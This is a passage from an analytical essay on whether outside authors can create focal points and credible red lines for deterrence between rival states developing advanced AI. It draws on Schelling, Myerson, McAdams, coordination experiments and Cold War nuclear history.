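The example also shows that a text can do little when beliefs are far from the thresholds. If B were almost certain that A would adopt line 2, because A's officials had talked only about that line for years, an outside paper would probably not raise its estimate to 0.6.

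### Governments can talk to each other

Schelling's parachutists needed the bridge as a meeting point because they had no radio. Governments can communicate through embassies, so they may not need an outsider to suggest a focal point.

Schelling thought focal points still matter in open bargaining, though with less force. Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would accept rather than fail to agree. Each side could hold out for more, but each knows that the other would give way in the end, so argument alone doesn't tell them where to stop. They need an outcome at which each can expect the other to stand firm. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

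Schelling points to the contributions that governments made to UNRRA, the relief agency set up during the Second World War. After considering many formulas, they settled on 1 per cent of gross national product, about the simplest rule possible. Schelling admits that the United States had wanted that rule, so the case doesn't show how much its simplicity mattered and how much American influence did.

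He made a similar point about fact-finding reports, which are the closest thing in his book to a policy paper. He thought these reports may help negotiators agree less because of their facts than because they make a specific suggestion, which fills a gap the negotiators could not fill themselves. If that is right, an author who wants to influence governments should propose one definite line rather than survey the options.

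Schelling also described how a party could undermine a focal point it disliked. It can "find multiple definitions for all the terms" and add so much noise that nobody can make out the original signal. When he gave people a puzzle about dividing a tax between two players with unequal incomes, most divided it in proportion to income, but when he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares. A government could easily use this tactic against a red line at "fully automated AI research", since experts already disagree about what the phrase covers.

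### When a state crosses the line

Suppose the text leads both states to adopt line 1. B then crosses it, and A must choose between sabotaging B's project and acquiescing. The result depends on how much A would lose from each option.

| Case | Cost of sabotage | Cost of acquiescing | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motive | 2 | 1 | Acquiesce |
| Weak motive, with a commitment | 2 | 1 plus a penalty of more than 1 | Sabotage |
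| Strong motive | 2 | 5 | Sabotage |

In the first case, the line does not deter B, because B can work out that A will do nothing if B crosses it. Publicising the line more widely or defining it more clearly would make no difference, because B already knows exactly where it is but doubts that A would act. As in the mobilisation game, only a commitment can change that. Here, it must reduce A's payoff from acquiescing by more than 1.

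The third case is what Schelling called a warning, which needs no commitment as long as B knows A's costs. But B may not know whether A's true cost of acquiescing is 5 or 1, and an outside author can only guess.

The first stage also depends on the second, because the payoffs of 3 and 2 for agreeing on a line apply only if crossing it would bring a response. If both governments expect that neither would respond, they have no reason to care which line they adopt, and a text that led them to the same one would achieve nothing.

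A text could still affect the second stage in two ways. The first is persuasion, since the costs in the table are A's own estimates. If A's officials put the cost of acquiescing at 1 because they doubt that superintelligence is possible, a good argument might raise their estimate to 5. That would make them willing to act, though B would also have to notice that they had changed their minds.

The other way is through reputation. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines two players, one living north and the other south of a field where fruit ripens every day. An old fence crosses the field, and because it is the most conspicuous thing there, each player picks only the fruit on his own side. One bush has grown through the fence. The players may fight over that bush day after day, at a cost to both, because each expects that if he ever gave way, the other would claim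 the whole field.

In the same way, A might lose 1 directly by letting B cross line 1, and much more if B then concluded that it could cross every other line too. If the further loss is more than 1, A will respond. The line has then helped make the threat credible, and an author who made the line conspicuous would deserve some of the credit.

But this works only if both governments already regard the line as one A defends. If the line exists only in a private paper, A can let B cross it without losing reputation, because A never said it would respond. The mechanism is also dangerous because, as Myerson notes, neighbours who see their boundary in slightly different places may each take the other's defence for an attack.

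### Threats need promises

A line is supposed to separate what a state may do from what it may not, so the threatener must be expected both to punish a state that crosses it and to spare one that doesn't. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) measures the deterrent value of a punishment as proportional to the chance that the threatener would carry it out after a provocation, minus the chance that it would carry it out without one.

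Suppose B thinks A would sabotage its project with probability 0.8 if B crosses the line and 0.1 if B stays behind it. Crossing the line then raises the risk of sabotage by 0.7. If A is so suspicious that it might well attack even a permitted project, crossing might raise the risk only from 0.6 to 0.8. B then has little reason to hold back, even though A has become more threatening overall.

An author can help with the second figure by describing clearly what states may do without fear of attack, but only A can convince B that A would show this restraint. Myerson expects restraint to be the harder thing for the strongest countries to promise credibly, because rivals worry that a powerful state will use its strength whenever it likes. This is a problem for a proposal by three authors in the United States, where readers may be more interested in how to threaten China than in how to reassure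 it.

### Where suggestion fails

Choosing between line 1 and line 2 is a coordination problem, though other parts of a deterrence regime may not be. Myerson illustrates coordination with a group of strangers who sit in a circle wearing name tags. Each writes down one name. If they all write the same name, each gets $100 and the person they named gets $200. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all name the person wearing the crown, even though it doesn't change the payoffs.

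If each player instead got $100 every time anyone wrote his name, each would do best by writing his own, and a crown of any size would not change that.

The second game, like the prisoners' dilemma, has one equilibrium. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, explains that law deals with a prisoners' dilemma by having a third party, the state, penalize the tempting choice. Rival states have no such third party above them. They can sometimes use their future relations as a penalty, as in Myerson's two-stage game, but a suggestion alone gives them no reason to avoid the tempting choice.

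In MAIM, agreeing on a red line looks like a coordination problem, at least if both governments want one. Leaving one's own AI projects open to sabotage looks more like a prisoners' dilemma, because a state may prefer to protect its data centres whether or not its rival does the same. If so, each government would still protect its data centres even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang persuaded everyone that mutual vulnerability was best for all.

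Fear can make a better equilibrium hard to reach. In Myerson's game with a friendly and an aggressive equilibrium, a player who thinks the other will be friendly with probability *p* expects a payoff of 5*p* from being friendly and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from being aggressive. Being friendly is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that gave its rival an even chance of being friendly would therefore be aggressive, though it would much prefer both to be friendly.

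One player's public endorsement of friendship would not reassure the other much. A player who plans to be aggressive gets 4 if the other is friendly and only 2 if not, so it also has reason to praise friendship. In the game with two lines, if A announces that it will adopt line 2, B can believe it, because A would lose from a mismatch too. Authors who want governments to agree on a line therefore have an easier task than authors who want them to trust each other.

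### Arbitration without force

Myerson also asks how someone who cannot compel anyone can settle a dispute. In his numerical example, two players find something worth 9. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything.

In two equilibria, one player claims the prize and the other defers, so each equilibrium amounts to a rule about who owns it. If the players have no such rule, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each claims the prize nine times out of ten. Claiming then brings a nine-in-ten chance of losing 1 and a one-in-ten chance of winning 9, so the average gain is zero because losses from fighting cancel out the value of the prize.

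Suppose the two players ask a friend to toss a coin and name the owner of the prize. The friend has no power over them, but once he names one player, the other expects that player to claim the prize and does better by deferring. Each player can now expect an average payoff of 4.5.

The loser, however, would like someone else to toss another coin. Myerson concludes that such arbitration works only if the players agree on who has jurisdiction and when a decision is final. He thinks this may explain why many societies have consulted oracles, since the loser cannot appeal if a god refuses to answer the same question twice. The players can also appoint a leader, by almost any method. On the imaginary island of his earlier essay, they might choose the tallest person or the winner of a chess tournament. They obey the leader because everyone expects everyone else to. For the same reason, they would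 ignore a former leader who kept making announcements, which would be "irrelevant cheap talk", meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody.

Schelling was more hopeful about people without any recognised position. His bystander had no special status until he stepped into the road. Schelling also thought that leaderless people who wanted to revolt might act together on a signal from an outsider whose only claim to leadership was the ability to send it.

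The two accounts are consistent because the drivers in the jam were in a different position from governments choosing a red line. The drivers had to move soon, they could all see the bystander, and nobody else was directing traffic. Governments can wait for years. If one of them dislikes the line in a famous paper, it can hold out for another paper or pay an institute to write one. This is Myerson's problem of appeals, and the number of rival AI proposals suggests that the problem is real. An outsider is therefore most likely to succeed in a crisis, when governments have no time to look for alternatives and might adopt whatever proposal is already available.

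### Publicity, uniqueness and reputation

*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) applies Schelling's idea to law. McAdams argues that law can change behaviour by showing people what to expect of each other, and not only through penalties, as most economists who study law assume. If drivers have no settled habit about which side to use and a government announces that everyone should drive on the left, they may all do it even if they know that the police will never enforce the rule. Each expects the others to have heard the announcement, and nobody wants a head-on collision.

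People outside government can also create focal points. McAdams imagines two people who lose each other in a town with three likely meeting places. Each knows that the other reads the local newspaper every morning, and that day's front page has a story about one of the three places. The story will probably make them more likely to go there, even though the editor didn't intend to help them and they may not respect the paper. An author whom governments distrust might therefore still create a focal point, at least in principle.

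McAdams gives three reasons why a state's announcement will often work better than a private party's, and they are a useful test for a published strategy.

A message can coordinate people only if it is common knowledge, or close to it. New laws get into the news, and people learn what they say because breaking them may bring a penalty. Anyone can read a published strategy paper, including officials in Beijing, but nobody is penalized for not reading it, so an official in Washington who knows the paper well cannot assume that the person who matters in Beijing has read it. If an author briefs each government privately and neither knows about the other's briefing, both may be persuaded and still not know what to expect from each other. Schelling's mediator avoided this problem by telling each player that he was saying the same thing to the other.

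**Uniqueness.** Suppose people need a common system of measurement and have three to choose from, each with many supporters. One more endorsement will change nothing unless something sets it apart. If religious leaders back all three systems and the only government backs the third, people may settle on the third because no other endorsement comes from a government. McAdams notes that if several local governments back different systems and a single religious leader backs one of them, the religious leader may stand out instead.

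That second case is more encouraging for non-state authors. An outsider's proposal will be most noticeable when governments say nothing about red lines or contradict each other. McAdams also observes that two parties with different preferences may fail to agree by talking, because each tries to convince the other that it is already committed to its preferred outcome. If A had announced line 1 and B had announced line 2, a paper from outside could break the tie. But if A had announced line 1 and B had said nothing, B would learn more about A's intentions from A's announcement than from any paper.

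When officials announce a convention and people follow it, the officials gain a reputation because they seem to have predicted what would happen. People then have more reason to expect others to follow their next announcement. A new author has no such record, and one is hard to build in deterrence. Anyone can see that drivers are keeping to the left, but if no state crosses a red line, observers can't easily tell whether the states accepted the line or were never close to crossing it.

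McAdams presents his theory as needing testing, and he does not think coordination makes penalties unnecessary. His argument is strongest where people mainly want to match what others do. It also applies to disputes between parties with opposed interests, provided both want to avoid the worst outcome. Two nuclear powers fit that description, but the more the losing side dislikes the suggested line, the more it will gain by questioning whether anyone else is following it.

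### Judging instead of proposing

An outsider might also be useful after governments have chosen a line, by saying whether someone has crossed it.

In his article on Schelling, Myerson argues that a deterrent strategy works only if adversaries understand it in detail and can judge whether the threatener has followed it. If the terms are vague, a government will be tempted to say that the present case doesn't count whenever acting would be burdensome. This is a stronger objection to vague red lines than the complaint that they confuse the other side, because vagueness also weakens the threatener's own resolve.

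Myerson qualifies this in a later essay. No finite number of words can describe exactly what a government wants to deter, and if it tries to list precise conditions, a rival may find a way to meet them all and still do as much harm. He therefore recommends stating general principles and relying on a sympathetic audience to interpret them. He thinks the best judges are independent observers abroad. They must be free to criticise the government when it acts wrongly, but not so hostile that they would refuse to admit when it acts rightly. Their public judgements should also broadly match what the adversary really thinks.

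Private institutes could do some of this work, and it would suit them better than trying to make threats credible. But if intelligence services struggle to follow a rival's AI projects, private observers would mostly depend on what governments chose to tell them.

### What a mediator can do in private

An author who publishes a paper says the same thing to everyone, but a mediator can talk to each side alone, which matters a great deal.

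*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator, who can only recommend a settlement, with an arbitrator, who can enforce one. In the model, two states dispute something of value, and war would destroy part of it. Each state is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani prove that the best mediator prevents war as often as the arbitrator does.

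For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 and war would reduce it to 0.8. Two equally matched states would each expect 0.4 from fighting. A strong state fighting a weak one would expect nine-tenths of what was left, or 0.72. A strong state offered half the prize should therefore accept if it knows its opponent is strong, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, and fight if it knows its opponent is weak, since 0.72 is more than 0.5. If it isn't sure, it should accept as long as it puts the chance of a weak opponent at no more than about 31 per cent.

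The mediator uses this uncertainty. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes giving the strong side 0.72 and sometimes proposes an equal split. The mediator also proposes an equal split when the two sides are equally strong. A strong state offered an equal split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and if the mediator mixes the two proposals in the right proportions, that state has no reason to fight.

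For this to work, the mediator has to meet each side in private, ask how strong it is and keep the answer secret. The mediator must also sometimes abandon the talks when both sides claim to be strong, and war follows. Without that risk, weak states would always lie. Hörner and colleagues find that simple forms of direct talks cannot do as well as mediation when war is very destructive or the states are very uncertain about each other's strength. A weak state has less to fear from admitting its weakness to a discreet mediator than to its opponent.

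*Dispute Resolution Institutions* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports a further problem with peace talks. They make peace more likely for a given level of armament, but they also lead states to arm more, which eventually results in more war. A form of mediation that draws on Myerson's work does better.

None of these methods can work through the text of a public strategy, because readers don't confide in a text, and weak and strong states read the same advice. The two approaches also partly conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, whereas in the mediation model peace sometimes depends on a strong state not finding out that its rival is weak. If everyone knew that one country's AI projects were easy to sabotage and the other's were not, the stronger country might demand more than an even-handed red line.

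The same people could write a paper and also mediate in private, but both governments would need to trust them with secrets. The model also assumes that the mediator has no bias, a condition that someone who has published a strategy for one side would find it hard to meet.

### Paying a price at home

A text may affect credibility indirectly if a government publicly adopts it. In the example above, A would let B cross the line because A would lose 1 by acquiescing and 2 by sabotaging the project. If A's president had promised on television to stop any project that crossed line 1, voters might punish the president for backing down. The threat would be credible if that punishment added more than 1 to the loss from acquiescing.

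Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. James Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), arguing that leaders who escalate a dispute in public and then back down suffer at home, so a leader who is only bluffing has reason not to escalate. Rivals can therefore learn something from a public threat that they could not learn from a private one.

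The best evidence for the effect comes from surveys. In experiments Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans read about an international crisis and disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start.

The historical evidence is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders in real crises usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

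It is hard to settle the matter from history because, as Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001, leaders who expect a heavy punishment for backing down will try not to back down. The highest audience costs may therefore never be observed. The surveys show that the disapproval is real, but not that it is large enough to push a government into a dangerous attack.

A well-known text could make breaking a promise slightly more damaging for a president who has endorsed the red line it sets out. Journalists and opponents can quote the text back, which makes it harder to pretend that the promise meant something else. Until the president endorses it, though, he or she can ignore the text and lose nothing.

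Domestic politics may also lead rivals who understand it to believe the policy's threat but doubt its promise of restraint. Myerson thinks voters readily see why their leaders must carry out threats, but less readily see why leaders must also keep promises of restraint. A president who failed to sabotage a dangerous project might lose votes at the next election, while one who sabotaged a permitted project might not.

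Another difficulty is that MAIM's first step is covert sabotage. Voters can't see whether an intelligence agency has corrupted a rival's training run, so they can't punish a president who promised to do it and then did nothing. Audience costs could make threats of open attacks, such as bombing, more credible because voters can see whether they happen, but those attacks carry the greatest risk of war.

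## Do people follow an outsider's suggestion in experiments?

Schelling's evidence that people follow a mediator came from fifteen people and a single puzzle. Researchers have since run larger experiments, most with money at stake, comparing players who receive a suggestion with players who don't. Suggestions change what people choose, but less reliably than Schelling's puzzle implies, and some kinds have very little effect.

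### A spinner, a lottery and a quiz

*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an experiment testing McAdams's theory that law can create a focal point. Of the 103 undergraduates recruited, eight served as leaders and the other 95 played Hawk/Dove, a game in which two players each choose to be aggressive or to defer. If one is aggressive and the other defers, the aggressive player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets $1 if both defer and loses $1 if both are aggressive.

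Like Myerson's dispute over a prize, this game has two equilibria in which one player wins outright and a third in which both choose at random. Each player averages 50 cents by choosing at random and would average $1 by following a coin toss. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing by going along with the result and so is tempted to ignore it.

Each student played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In the instructions, McAdams and Nadler used neutral codes for the two choices and told players they could ignore any message. Some groups received no message. In others, an experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round, and it pointed to one of the two equilibria in which one player wins outright. In the remaining groups, a student leader wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. Some leaders got the role by lottery, and others by scoring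 highest on a quiz about a recent state primary election. The researchers privately told the leaders what to write, so that the suggestions came in the same order as the spinner's and differed only in their apparent source.

| Source of the suggestion | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader picked by lottery | 74% |
| Leader picked by quiz score | 76% |

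Players who saw no message matched the suggestion by chance about half the time. The spinner's result raised that rate by 14 percentage points, even though everyone could see that it was random. This supports Schelling's claim that a signal can work without any authority behind it.

The quiz winners did only two points better than the lottery winners, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.79). The lottery winners' nine-point lead over the spinner could also be luck (p = 0.13), but the quiz winners' lead over the spinner is less likely to be (p = 0.04). A human speaker probably influences players more than a spinner does, and knowing about elections seems to add little. Relevant expertise might add more, since election results have no bearing on how to play Hawk/Dove. McAdams and Nadler suspect that a stronger credential would have had a larger effect.

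After the last round, the players rated how fair their opponents had been. They generally thought deferring was fair regardless of the message, but they thought aggression was fair only when the message had recommended it. Even an arbitrary signal seems able to give people a sense of who is entitled to what.

McAdams and Nadler ran only two sessions of 10 to 14 students for each condition, so one unusual group could have moved a figure by several points. The percentages are also for individuals, but coordination needs both players. If the players in a pair decide independently and each follows the suggestion 76 per cent of the time, both follow it in only about 58 per cent of pairs.

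### A rule that nobody enforces

In a follow-up, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler (2008) used stories instead of abstract games. They asked 361 people to imagine that a thief had stolen their kitten and that a woman or man called Morgan had bought it in good faith. Each claimant had to either insist on keeping the kitten or give in, without knowing what the other would do. Some participants read that the law gave the kitten to Morgan, and others read that no court had ever decided the question. Both groups read that the police and courts would do nothing.

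In one version of the story, if both claimants insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might put it down. Both would see that as the worst outcome, which makes the dispute a Hawk/Dove game. In the other version, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away. Insisting was then the better choice whatever Morgan did, as in a prisoners' dilemma, so a focal point should make no difference.

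In the Hawk/Dove version, hearing that the law favoured Morgan reduced the share of people who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent. In the prisoners' dilemma version, the share barely changed, from 66 to 64 per cent. If people had given in simply out of respect for the law, they should have done so in both versions. However, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A second experiment gave a clearer result. McAdams and Nadler asked 92 law students to imagine negotiating a contract in which only the remedy for a breach remained unsettled. When both sides preferred any contract to none, learning that the law's default rule favoured the other side cut the share who insisted on their preferred remedy from 72 to 42 per cent. When each side preferred no contract to the other's remedy, the share fell only from 90 to 78 per cent. This time the difference between the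 two effects was statistically significant. The disputes in both experiments were hypothetical, though, and people may give in more readily when they have nothing real to lose.

In the cat dispute, the 97 people who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved ignored the law almost entirely. They mostly insisted, even when the cat might die. Governments often talk about territory or technology in terms of what they deserve, and a focal point may have little influence on a government that really thinks that way.

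### Suggestions that players have reason to follow

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people follow any suggestion or only sensible ones. Their 192 participants were mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, and the game resembled Hawk/Dove. A player who was aggressive towards a deferential opponent got 9 and the opponent got 3. If both deferred, each got 7, and if both were aggressive, neither got anything.

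A computer drew a recommended outcome at random and privately told each player only that player's part in it. Everyone knew the odds of each outcome. Such a scheme is self-enforcing if each player does best by following the recommendation whenever the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich tried four schemes:

- The "Nash" scheme picked one player to be aggressive and the other to defer, with equal odds.
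- The "good" scheme added a one-in-three chance that both should defer.
- The "bad" scheme sometimes told both to be aggressive. It was still self-enforcing, but it left both players worse off than if they had chosen at random.
- The "very good" scheme told both to defer 80 per cent of the time, which would have paid best if everyone had obeyed. But a player told to defer could guess that the other had probably received the same advice, and could gain by being aggressive.

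| Scheme | Average payoff if both always follow | Self-enforcing? | Followed | Expected if players ignored it | Both players followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 53% | 53% |
| Nash | 6.00 | Yes | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| Bad | 4.80 | Yes | 54% | 48% | 27% |
| Very good | 6.80 | No | 60% | 58% | 38% |

The fifth column gives the rate at which players would have matched the recommendations by chance if they had played the game's random equilibrium. Under the good and Nash schemes, players followed the recommendations 20 and 17 percentage points more often than that. Under the very good scheme the difference was only two points, although that scheme offered everyone the most money. Many players evidently saw that the other player had a reason to cheat. Asking rival states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage has the same problem.

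Even the better schemes raised players' earnings only slightly. Players averaged 5.39 a round without recommendations, 5.44 under the good scheme and 5.65 under the Nash scheme. Full compliance with the good scheme would have brought 6.33. When only about half of pairs comply, losses among the rest offset much of the gain from coordination.

### Doubt about the other side

A player may reject a recommendation because it seems unfair, or because the other player might not follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found a way to separate these motives. They gave people private recommendations in another Hawk/Dove game, using a self-enforcing scheme that paid better than playing without recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time.

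Cason and Sharma then had people play against computer programs that always followed their recommendations, and the players became willing to follow their own. The players still complied when a real person received the program's earnings, a version that tested whether they had complied only because they didn't mind earning less than a machine. They had refused earlier mainly because they doubted that a human opponent would comply, rather than because they disliked unequal earnings.

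This result is closely relevant to deterrence between states, because a government might accept a red line and still ignore it if it suspected that its rival would ignore it too. The experiment solved this problem by giving people an opponent that had to follow the suggestion, but no outside author can bind a rival state in that way.

### When the suggestion favours one side

*Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) reports an experiment with 288 people, mostly students, in Istanbul. Two players each chose A or B. If they chose different letters, the player who chose A got a larger payoff than the player who chose B. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing. A computer recommended A to one player and B to the other, and both knew this. The researchers varied how unequal the two payoffs were.

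Players who were told to choose A, the favourable letter, nearly always did. The response to an unfavourable recommendation depended heavily on the payoffs.

| Larger and smaller payoffs | Followed the unfavourable recommendation | Followed the favourable recommendation | Chance that the other follows above which the disadvantaged player gains by complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% | 59% |
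| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% | 65% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% | 71% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% | 91% |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% | 93% |

Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. When following the suggestion would give them only 1 and the other player 10, some people would rather both got nothing, and they lose only 1 by refusing.

The last column of the table suggests that doubt about the other player may also have mattered. It comes from comparing the smaller payoff, which a disadvantaged player gets if both comply, with the larger payoff, which that player gets by refusing if the other unexpectedly gives way. With payoffs of 10 and 1, complying earns more only if the other player follows the favourable recommendation more than 91 per cent of the time. Players followed it 87 per cent of the time, so refusing earned slightly more on average. The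 same was true with payoffs of 13 and 1. When a suggestion offers one side very little, even a slight doubt that the other side will follow it is enough to make refusing the better choice.

In the earlier game with two red lines, the state that accepted its rival's preferred line got 2 and the rival got 3. Those payoffs are about as unequal as 10 and 7, and most students followed the suggestion when the payoffs were 10 and 7. A line that stopped one country's AI programme while hardly touching the other's would be more like 10 and 1. An author who wants both governments to accept a line therefore has to propose one that leaves the disadvantaged government with something it would not want to lose.

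Players were also generally more likely to follow a recommendation if, in the previous round, they had followed the recommendation and coordinated, or had refused it and failed to coordinate. For unfavourable recommendations, the difference reached about 30 percentage points. This fits McAdams's point about reputation.

In a later stage, Anbarcı and colleagues let one player in each pair decide whether to ask for recommendations. These players asked 78 per cent of the time, with no clear difference between the games. People were willing to consult a recommender while the recommendation might still favour them. Rival governments might likewise find it easier to agree on a procedure for choosing a line than on an already published line, because they can see whom the published line favours.

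### Prominence without a recommendation

An outcome can stand out without anyone recommending it. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that this kind of focal point easily fails when matching pays one player slightly more than the other. They asked people to imagine choosing between Chicago's Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street, with $100 for each player if both chose the same one. In another version, one player would get $110 and the other $100, and the building determined who got more. They also ran games for real money in which matching paid both players $5, or one player $5 and the other $6.

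People often coordinated on the option that stood out when payoffs were equal, but when payoffs were slightly unequal, they were much less drawn to it and many pairs failed to match. This seems to count against Schelling's expectation that focal points would work even when interests diverge.

It is also hard to reconcile with the spinner's success in a game where one player got $2 and the other nothing. The results probably differ because the Sears Tower is only a clue. Unequal payoffs give players another clue, and each may wonder which one the other is using. A spinner or a leader specifies the outcome just before play, including each player's part in it. If so, an author does better to recommend one line explicitly than to hope that governments will notice it. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because the games differed and were run by different people.

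Higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that they made players more likely to choose the prominent option when payoffs were identical, but not when payoffs were unequal.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that famous alternatives can also keep people from coordinating on the item that stands out. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a set of three. When the set was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only item that wasn't a president. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the obscure presidents, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin. When Shanghai, which is better known, then replaced Tianjin, still only 38 per cent chose the city, and the choices were spread across all three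 items.

The students could see which item was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich offered other students $5 for agreeing on the odd one out, 80 per cent picked Tianjin from the set with Lincoln and Washington, and 92 per cent picked Shanghai. But in the ordinary version, many chose a famous name and failed to match. Officials could likewise fail to coordinate on a red line that is the only one of its kind if it competes with several well-known proposals. They might all recognise that it is different without expecting each other to choose it.

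### Advice from someone who stands to gain

Players sometimes follow a suggestion even when it leaves both of them worse off than another equilibrium would. Researchers recommended an inferior equilibrium in two experiments from the 1990s, and 48 per cent of players followed the advice in one and 31 per cent in the other. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, asked whether it matters if the adviser has something to gain.

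Two players each chose *a*, *b* or *c*. They got 6 points each if both chose *a*, 5 if both chose *b*, 4 if both chose *c*, and nothing if their choices differed. Each point was worth 50 cents. A third person made no choice but received 5 points if the players matched on *b* and nothing otherwise. The third person therefore wanted them to choose *b*, even though the players earned most by matching on *a*.

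In one version, the third person advised the players, and everyone in that role recommended *b*. In another, the same advice came from people who had turned up for an unrelated, cancelled experiment and who received $6 whatever the players chose. Kuang and colleagues found that players were less influenced by the advice when the adviser would profit from it.

Despite this result, people may still trust some advisers who have a stake in the outcome. The interested advisers here asked both players to accept a little less so that the adviser could gain. When neutral advisers recommended *a*, which suited the players, 95 per cent followed them. No interested adviser recommended *a*, so we can't tell whether players would have followed one whose advice served everyone. In experiments by Schotter and Sopher, players advised their successors and earned more if the successors did well. McAdams and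 Nadler report that this advice was highly influential, even though it was private and the advisers had almost no information that their successors lacked.

An adviser's interests may therefore make a suggestion more persuasive to readers who share them. Rival governments have partly opposed interests, so an adviser whose interests reassure one may worry the other. Whether that applies to Schmidt and his co-authors depends on how each government sees them.

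### A mediator who hears secrets

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani proved that a mediator who hears each side in private can, in theory, prevent wars that direct talks would not. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this at Columbia University in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Pairs of players, who each knew only their own strength, had to divide a prize or fight over it. Some sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. Others reported their strength to a mediator, who recommended a division.

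Players were more truthful with the mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts. But they did not reach peace more often with a mediator, even when it was a computer running the best possible programme. The mediator's recommendations depended on what players reported, and players sometimes lied to it too. The most peaceful equilibrium was fragile, because a small amount of lying caused much more conflict.

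This seriously limits what governments can expect from mediation. The computer was neutral and discreet, and it applied the programme without mistakes. A human mediator between two nuclear powers would find it hard to match that, and the powers would have at least as much reason to lie as the participants did.

### From students to governments

The obstacles in these experiments probably apply to governments more than the successes do, because the laboratory made it easy for a suggestion to work. There was usually one recommender, players could not put off their choice, and everyone knew that the other players had received a message. The instructions listed the payoffs, and players usually learned after each round what their opponents had done. If people still doubted each other in those conditions, governments that hide their capabilities and get conflicting advice are likely to doubt each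 other more.

Higher stakes could instead make people more likely to follow a suggestion. The worst outcome in Hawk/Dove was the loss of a dollar, and two nuclear powers have much stronger reasons to avoid a clash. In the cat dispute, the people least likely to insist were those who put the cat's welfare first, knew the law favoured Morgan, and faced the risk that the cat might die. McAdams and Nadler infer from this that focal points matter most when fighting would do serious harm, and they expect the effect to extend to states that regard war as the worst result of a dispute. Parravano and Poulsen's discouraging result doesn't contradict this, because they raised the rewards for coordinating without making failure worse.

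In most of these games, one person made each choice. A government's choice may pass through ministries, intelligence agencies and military commands, some of which may never have seen the proposal. Officials may also calculate more carefully than students, which could make them better at recognising a self-enforcing suggestion but also quicker to notice when the other side has a reason to cheat.

Finally, none of these experiments tested a deterrent threat. When two aggressive players met in Hawk/Dove, both lost a dollar automatically, so neither had to decide whether to accept a further loss to punish the other for crossing a line. The experiments can therefore help answer whether an outsider can make rivals expect the same conduct of each other, but not whether an outsider can make either believe the other would retaliate.

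## Did civilian strategists shape nuclear deterrence between the superpowers?

The laboratory games left out the hardest part of deterrence, the decision to carry out a threat when doing so also harms the side that made it. The Cold War is a better test. The United States and the Soviet Union built a working deterrence regime while civilians who commanded no forces wrote much of its theory. The two states also signed the ABM Treaty on missile defences, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a precedent.

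Strategists' ideas may have shaped policy, or may only have been circulating when governments acted for other reasons. To tell which, it helps to ask whether a strategist published the idea before the government set the policy, whether an official adopted the idea, whether the rival government recognised it, and whether weapons or a treaty backed it.

| Idea | Early texts and talks | Who took it up in Washington | Soviet response | What gave it force |
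|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers must be able to survive a surprise attack | Secret RAND studies, 1954 and 1956 | The Air Force, in part | None needed | Alert bombers, buried missiles, submarines |
| Each side should spare the other's cities in a nuclear war | RAND briefings, 1960–61 | Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, 1962 | Rejection | New options in American war plans, but no agreement |
| The two leaders need a direct link | Proposals from 1958 on | The Kennedy administration, 1962 | Acceptance, April 1963 | An agreement, June 1963 |
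| Missile defences make war more likely | Studies and talks, early 1960s | McNamara, 1964–67 | Rejection in 1967, acceptance by 1972 | The ABM Treaty |

### Bombers that could survive an attack

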